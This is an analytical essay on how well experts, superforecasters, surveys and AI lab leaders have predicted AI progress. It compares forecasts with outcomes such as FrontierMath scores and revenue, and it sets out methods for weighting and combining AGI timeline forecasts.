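Low short-term forecasts had worked well until then. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa, Metaculus) asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The 73 people who answered gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. But in June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was still December 2035. Only 17 people had answered that question, which is stricter because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof.

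Specialists were surprised too. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses to the October papers. One of them, Tim Santens, had thought a result in the direction of the Riemann hypothesis was "complete science fiction". The full hypothesis followed on 20 November, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Todd found few people who had predicted anything like this. One was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whose July 2025 forecast was called "pure fantasy" by the AI critic Gary Marcus.

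Computers can't check most work as they check proofs, so moving every forecast 28 years earlier would be a mistake. Most forecasters don't seem to have expected this difference to matter so much. The researchers surveyed in 2023 even put computing and mathematical jobs among the last to be automated, so they misjudged which abilities would come first as well as how soon.

Todd wrongly expected a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many people still expect such a gap in other fields. In mathematics, AI crossed it in about 14 months, from Olympiad gold in July 2025 to the Navier–Stokes result.

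### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

Superforecasters had underestimated AI before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters at the company Hypermind predicted AI scores on two tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and MATH uses problems from American high-school mathematics contests. Planned Obsolescence reports that the superforecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH by June 2022 and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%.

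Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, but learned from the experience. In mid-2022 Steinhardt made new forecasts for July 2023, and the results fell near the middle of the forecast ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

The XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, compared experts with superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

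| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters were more so on every question. To see how strongly the results favour the experts, divide each of their probabilities by the superforecasters' and multiply the four ratios together:

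2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The four questions aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. Treated as a single test, they favour the experts' view of AI by about 2.8 to 1 (the geometric mean of the four ratios), a modest advantage. If they were independent, the ratio would be 65 to 1.

Over all 38 questions, the experts had almost no advantage. The most accurate group beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be chance. This is partly because experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the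 experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But assuming no change would have been wrong on all four AI results. Pooling the participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, but the pooled forecasts still didn't beat extending the trend.

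Another XPT forecast looked far too low long before it was due. Both groups expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained the previous year, cost more than $100 million. According to a comment on the article, the experts' first estimate was much higher, and they lowered it after discussing it with the others, so the debate made them less accurate.

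### LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026

AI has already passed several of the LEAP panel's forecasts for the end of 2026. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by then, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, also rose faster than forecast. Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but the best model had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

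According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the least cautious quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. If Todd's 53% is for the same problems, even their date was probably too late.

Todd thinks one cause was treating every percentage point as an equal step. While scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% resembles a rise from 10% to 20% more than one from 10% to 12%. A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, but the odds of solving a problem, *p*/(1 − *p*), can. Between November 2024 and December 2025 the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7%, which multiplied the odds by about 34 in 13 months. Extending that trend for nine more months gives odds of

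0.686 × 34^(9/13) ≈ 7.9,

or a score of 89% in September 2026. A straight line through the same two scores gives 67%. The actual score was 94%. Two points make a poor trend and this calculation has the benefit of hindsight, but it needs no special knowledge of AI.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons were tested much sooner. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two.

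Todd predicted 6 hours. In November, METR reported a 50% horizon of 27 hours. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, that corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, which is close to Todd's forecast and well above the panel's. This is only a rough guide to how the question will resolve, because METR obtained the 27-hour figure on newer, harder tasks.

Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.) The *AI 2027* scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

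Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress overall than has occurred. Its authors estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario. It is still one of the more accurate forecasts Todd examined.

By Todd's count, three of the five formal forecasts fell within the stated ranges and two were much too slow. That record is better than the typical panel member's, but Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and called them "rushed".

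### The same FrontierMath score, two verdicts

Todd cites AI's 40% score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 as evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI uses almost the same score, 40.7%, to show that another group was right. That group's median forecast, in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, was 40%.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
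|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

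The two sets of forecasters were very different. LEAP's panel has over 330 experts from several fields and 60 superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. Most had worked on or studied AI, generally for five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

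Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted the benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected it earlier, though the difference could easily be chance. Expecting AGI soon therefore doesn't seem to explain the group's accuracy. It more likely helped that they read a newsletter about AI progress, and so knew the benchmarks and how quickly scores on them tend to rise.

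When people answered mattered at least as much. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 24% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Epoch AI says the earlier group's median was about 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high. The nearly perfect 40% therefore combines forecasts near 10% and 50%, neither of which was especially close.

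The two reviews also stop at different dates. Epoch AI assessed forecasts for December 2025, before the score rose from 40% to 94%. Todd assessed forecasts for December 2026 and knew about that rise. Even so, it is odd that LEAP's panellists expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than AI Digest's had expected for the end of 2025, because LEAP's answered at least seven months later. Todd recalls that in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

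The reviews mostly agree where they cover similar topics. AI Digest's respondents underestimated the top Cybench score by 20 points. Some of them expected companies to hesitate to publish high scores on this test of hacking skills, because such scores would suggest that their models were dangerous. Respondents also underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that they would have forecast only $19.2 billion even if they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and assumed threefold growth, the top of the range many of them used. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

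Respondents could also give an 80% range for each answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges should contain the true value. On average, 81% did for the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. The benchmark average is based on just five outcomes, and only 70% of the Cybench ranges contained the true value, so one more surprise like that would have made the group look overconfident.

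### Why forecasts of GDP and jobs held up

Todd and most other forecasters underestimated AI's abilities and revenue, but they correctly expected that it would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

Both can be true because the revenue is small relative to the economy. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so annualised revenue of $100 billion equals roughly 0.3% of it, though many of the customers are abroad. Forecasters could have been wrong about revenue by a factor of three without needing to change their GDP forecasts.

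AI's effect on productivity has similar limits. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. As a rough rule,

gain in output ≈ share of work assisted × share of time saved

If AI saved a quarter of the time spent on those tasks, an invented but plausible figure, the total gain would be 1.4%. Over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that is about half a percentage point a year, which economists would struggle to distinguish from normal variation in growth.

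Forecasters deserve only limited credit for getting this right, because assuming no change takes no understanding of AI and is usually a good forecast for GDP and employment over a year or two. It was also a good forecast for many of the XPT's questions. AI Digest's respondents did predict a change in public concern, but only about a third as many Americans as they expected named technology as the country's main problem.

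The mathematics results illustrate how long economic effects can lag behind ability. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 papers that OpenAI released in October, but he expects that people who understood their new ideas would eventually find some. If so, the benefits will arrive years after the ability did, and forecasts that were right about GDP in 2026 could still be wrong about 2035.

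## How much weight should each source get?

Lab leaders' predicted dates have mostly been too early, while surveyed researchers' have mostly been too late. Someone who needs a date for AGI can trust one group, combine them, or ignore both and extrapolate from trends. People have made good arguments for each option.

### Surveys, leaders, everyone or no one

One reason to give weight to surveys is that researchers have less at stake than the people who run AI companies, who tend to believe in AGI and gain from saying that it is near. Grace and colleagues admit that experts in many fields forecast badly and that their own respondents show signs of it. But they say that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that researchers know the technology well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, gave another reason for optimism about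 expert forecasts. Nobody can predict a particular breakthrough, but progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular over longer periods, and experts who know such trends can use them to make predictions.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, though. If most researchers expect slow progress for the same mistaken reason, a larger survey will give the same wrong date more precisely. The median forecast for solving a Millennium problem came from a large survey and was still 28 years too late.

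In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) uses two of Musk's predictions to argue against relying on technology leaders' forecasts. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026, he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital "at a superhuman level" by the end of 2027. Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet each time and got no reply. Marcus thinks Musk simply moved the date, but the new milestone is also harder than the old one. Sceptics can be wrong too, as Marcus was about Schmidt's forecast for mathematics.

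People who prefer the leaders' predictions can cite Todd, who found that the leaders had recently missed by the least. 80,000 Hours says they have the best view of the next generation of models, but expects progress to be slower than they predict, though "maybe only by a few years". Readers could correct for this bias if it were consistent, but Murati's date was much too late and Musk's were much too early.

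80,000 Hours gives every group some weight. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts expect a much longer wait. It argues that if 30% of experts said your plane was going to explode, you would act even though the other experts disagreed. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it helps less with choosing a date. "Some weight" could mean 10% or 60%, so people can pick whichever weights give the answer they already favoured.

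That review mostly favors reasoning from trends over relying on opinions, and there is good support for this. In a long study of political forecasting, experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament even the pooled forecasts didn't beat extending the current trend. But a trend only gives a date for reaching some number, and someone still has to decide which number means AGI.

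METR's time horizons are an example. If a 50% horizon of 27 hours keeps doubling every 3.6 months from November 2026, it will reach a working month (about 167 hours) in

3.6 × log₂(167/27) ≈ 9.5 months.

The trend will reach tasks as long as a 40-year career (about 80,000 hours) after 41.5 months, in spring 2030. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would do so in 2033. These dates are close because exponential growth makes the choice of threshold matter less. It matters much more whether software tasks with checkable answers are representative of all other work, which the trend can't show.

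Models based on computing power have a similar weakness. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the predicted date by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe the best-known model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It estimated when developers could afford about as much computation as the brain uses, with a median of around 2050. Later analyses with newer data give about 2030.

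### Three ways to combine forecasts

Forecasts need to be about the same milestone before they can be combined. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting sites must use narrow, checkable definitions of AGI, which probably makes their dates earlier than those from surveys. The calculations below assume that the forecasts already refer to the same milestone.

The simplest method is to average the probabilities for each year. If two sources give AGI a chance of *P*₁(*t*) and *P*₂(*t*) of arriving within *t* years, and their weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1, the combined chance is

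*P*(*t*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*t*).

Another method averages the waits on a log scale. With median waits of *T*₁ and *T*₂ years, this gives a weighted geometric mean:

*T* = *T*₁^*w*₁ × *T*₂^*w*₂.

On this scale, the difference between 3 and 6 years counts as much as the difference between 12 and 24. This suits forecasts whose errors grow with the length of the wait, and it keeps one very large answer from dominating the result.

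The last method corrects each source for its past errors before averaging:

*T* = (*c*₁*T*₁)^*w*₁ × (*c*₂*T*₂)^*w*₂.

Here *c* is the source's typical delay ratio (actual wait divided by predicted wait).

As an illustration, suppose that a leader expects AGI in 3 years and a survey gives a median of 24. The middle of Todd's range for a six-month prediction is 12 months, so double the leader's wait to 6 years. Halve the survey's wait to 12. Halving is only a guess, because the surveys' errors have varied so much. With equal weights, the combined wait is

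√(6 × 12) ≈ 8.5 years,

or mid-2035 if both waits start at the end of 2026.

The corrections don't change the result here, since √(3 × 24) is also 8.5. With equal weights, doubling one number and halving the other always cancels out. But the corrections bring the two sources closer together, which makes the choice of method less important. To compare the methods, we can assume that under each source's forecast, AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does.

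| Method | Median wait from 3 and 24 years | Median wait from 6 and 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 7.2 years | 8.3 years |
| Geometric mean of the waits | 8.5 years | 8.5 years |
| Ordinary mean of the waits | 13.5 years | 9 years |

Averaging waits also hides disagreement. With the uncorrected forecasts, averaging the probabilities gives a 21% chance that AGI takes more than 30 years, because it allows for the possibility that the survey is right. A single curve of the same kind with a median of 8.5 years gives only 9%. Averaging the probabilities is better for planning around a range of dates.

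However, averaging probabilities reduces the influence of very confident answers. In the 2023 survey data, Adamczewski found that the average roughly matched the geometric mean of the odds only after raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every one above 90% to 90%. Adamczewski considered this adjustment extreme because the survey had explicitly asked about the 10% and 90% points.

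### What drives the answer

The table below changes one part of the illustration at a time and uses the geometric mean throughout.

| Change | Leader's wait | Survey's wait | Leader's weight | Combined wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 50% | 8.5 |
| Correct only the leader | 6 | 24 | 50% | 12 |
| Correct only the survey | 3 | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| Triple the leader's wait instead of doubling it | 9 | 12 | 50% | 10.4 |
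| Trust the leader more | 6 | 12 | 75% | 7.1 |
| Trust the survey more | 6 | 12 | 25% | 10.1 |
| Use the survey's question about occupations, halved | 6 | 46.5 | 50% | 16.7 |
| Correct the survey by its error on the Millennium problem (0.06) | 6 | 1.4 | 50% | 2.9 |

Raising the leader's weight from 25% to 75% changes the estimate by only three years, although people argue most about whom to trust. Without the corrections, the same shift would change it by about nine years, from 14.3 to 5. Using the survey's question about occupations instead of the one about tasks adds eight years. Treating one very large forecasting error in mathematics as typical of everything researchers predict produces the most extreme result.

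The combined wait also depends on when each forecast starts. The survey's 24-year wait began in 2023, so its halfway point, 12 years later, is 2035, about 9 years from the end of 2026. Using 9 years instead of 12 shortens the combined wait to 7.3 years.

Choosing forecasters by ability clearly helps on questions that are settled quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters. The ten best programs together nearly tied with the professionals, scoring 0.26 points per question below them, while a team of all 274 programs, weighted equally, scored 12.08 points below. But the organisers could identify the best programs from their results on many settled questions, and nobody has a similar record for AGI.

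### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

The corrections assume that a source's errors over months are informative about its errors over decades. Even if they are, it isn't obvious how to apply the corrections. Leaders' six-month predictions took up to 18 months to come true, which could mean that their predictions take up to three times as long as predicted or that they come true up to a year late. For a leader who expects AGI in three years, the first reading allows up to nine years and the second only four. The record of short-term predictions can't show which reading is right.

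The underlying trends have been steady, which is one reason to expect accuracy to carry over. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and software that lets them act as agents. So far all four have. Todd's mistakes were mostly about speed, so someone who understood the causes in 2025 would still have had a useful picture in late 2026.

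AI's growing role in AI research could also make long forecasts err in the same direction as short ones. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by Tom Davidson in which even partial automation of research speeds up the rest. AI may then go from helping researchers a little to being able to replace them in a few years rather than decades, in which case the surveys' dates would again be too late. But automation might be needed just to keep progress at its current rate as new discoveries get harder, and shortages of hardware or data could still slow it.

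The main reason for doubt is that the remaining skills may be harder. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people in the industry had hoped that training models on mathematics and code would also make them better at messier, hard-to-check work, but during 2025 it became clear that this wasn't happening as hoped. Good predictions about coding may therefore be little help in judging when AI will be able to manage people or run a company. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields are left.

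Slow adoption could cause further delay. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began using electricity. Such a delay matters for forecasts of economic change, and somewhat for forecasts that use LEAP's definition, which requires AGI to be on sale. It is no reason to change a forecast of when AI will first have the necessary abilities.

Skill at forecasting doesn't always carry over, even between short-range questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because people and programs that predict other subjects very well underestimate AI every year. In early summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, and it did so in September. Some experts don't think the anomaly is real. But AI forecasting programs also did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how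 an election result would affect the stock market, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed the AI Digest survey, in which people forecast both benchmark results and the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. Those who were more accurate about benchmarks didn't tend to give earlier or later dates for high-level machine intelligence. The short-range record supports moving leaders' dates later and surveys' dates earlier more than it supports any particular multiplier.

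### Four leaders are not four witnesses

By early 2026 Musk, Amodei, Legg and Hassabis all expected some form of very advanced AI by about 2030. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached this view separately. They follow the same research, watch the same trends, compete for the same investors and hire from the same small group of people, so if one of them makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too.

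Statisticians can estimate how many independent forecasters a group is worth. If *n* equally accurate forecasters make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, which is an invented but plausible figure, four leaders are worth about 1.2. A hundred would be worth only 1.25.

Surveys have the same problem to a lesser degree, since researchers read the same papers and were surprised by the same products. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,714 people who answered the 2023 question about tasks would count as only 3.3 independent forecasters. Using weights of 1.2 for the leaders and 3.3 for the researchers in the illustration would give the leaders about a quarter of the total weight and produce a combined wait of ten years. A quarter would be too little if an individual leader knows much more than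 an individual researcher, as Todd's results suggest.

Treating the leaders' predictions as independent can badly distort a forecast. The outsider described earlier gave AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and raised it to 27% after hearing one leader predict it, which multiplied the odds by 1.5. Four independent predictions like that would multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5, and raise the chance to 56%. If the other three leaders are only repeating conclusions from the same evidence, the chance should stay near 27%.

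Spending on AI isn't fully independent evidence either. Sarma and colleagues count investment as a strong signal because companies are risking their own money. But the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, and some may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind a competitor.

The same caution applies to the general move towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues find this move more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power all show it. These methods work differently, but the people using them all saw ChatGPT, so their forecasts may have moved for the same reason.

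### What older predictions can teach

Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found only one major wave of failed AGI predictions in the past. Hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, while the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that made decisions in one narrow field. If this account is right, the history is very little evidence for many critics' argument that experts have always predicted AGI too early, so today's dates must be too early as well.

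Some of the most famous predictions are also unreliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had many other errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". But Minsky was too optimistic in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

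The 1972 survey of computer scientists looks more accurate than the pioneers' predictions, because the largest group of respondents correctly expected a wait of more than 50 years. This is a slight reason to give surveys more weight than well-known enthusiasts, though most respondents' dates were still too early.

In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, warned that predictions can also be too conservative, because forecasters tend to extend straight lines when technology grows exponentially. More than sixty years later, Todd made a similar mistake with scores on mathematics tests.

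*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that people tend to predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths, as a popular theory claimed. The most common prediction, whenever it was made, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which would be a strong reason to ignore expertise altogether.

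That last result was a mistake. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, so forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. They agreed, and Armstrong supplied new figures.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
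|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although this doesn't show which is more accurate. AGI researchers, the group most like today's lab leaders, were the most prone to predicting AI in a couple of decades. AI Impacts adds that, apart from very old predictions, earlier and later ones put AI a similar number of years away, which is weak evidence that people weren't responding much to events. But the collection of predictions is small and comes mostly from the few social circles that Muehlhauser identified.

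Ten years after Grace's correction, Sarma and colleagues repeated the mistaken result in their review. They had checked every citation against its source, but the mistake was in the source. Their judgment of the forecasting methods doesn't depend on that result. They rate growth in computing power, investment and the shift towards earlier predicted dates as highly robust signals, though none of these gives a date by itself. They rate the continuation of past scaling trends as moderately robust and specific dates as weak. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are and don't measure how well they predict AGI.

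*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases and concludes that models do better than experts' judgment and that all predictions should express more uncertainty. But a prediction can be too uncertain to be useful. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy guessed that AI would take "five to 500 years", a range that is very likely to be right but too wide to help with planning.

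### Judging a new claim from an executive

Musk's prediction of August 2026 is a useful one to practise on.

1. **Copy the exact words, the date and any probability.** Musk said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and gave no probability.
2. **Turn the claim into a test.** Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting the part that someone could check, without making it weaker or stronger than the speaker intended. Here, a fair test might be whether AI outperforms the best professionals in every job done entirely on a computer.
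3. **Find the assumption that matters most.** Musk's 2024 prediction relied on rapid growth in AI hardware and on software breakthroughs. The new one needs those to improve every digital skill, including those that are hard to check.
4. **Look up the speaker's earlier dates.** Musk's deadline moved two years later in a little over two years, though the milestone also changed.
5. **Stretch the wait.** Musk allowed 16 months. Doubling that gives spring 2029 and tripling it gives the end of August 2030. Even tripling may be too little for someone whose earlier predictions still haven't come true.
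6. **Ask what is new.** A result that outsiders can examine deserves more weight than another leader's agreement. If the speaker offers no new evidence, your estimate should hardly change.
7. **Compare the claim with surveys and trends for the same milestone.** Then write down your own probability, and a date on which to check it.
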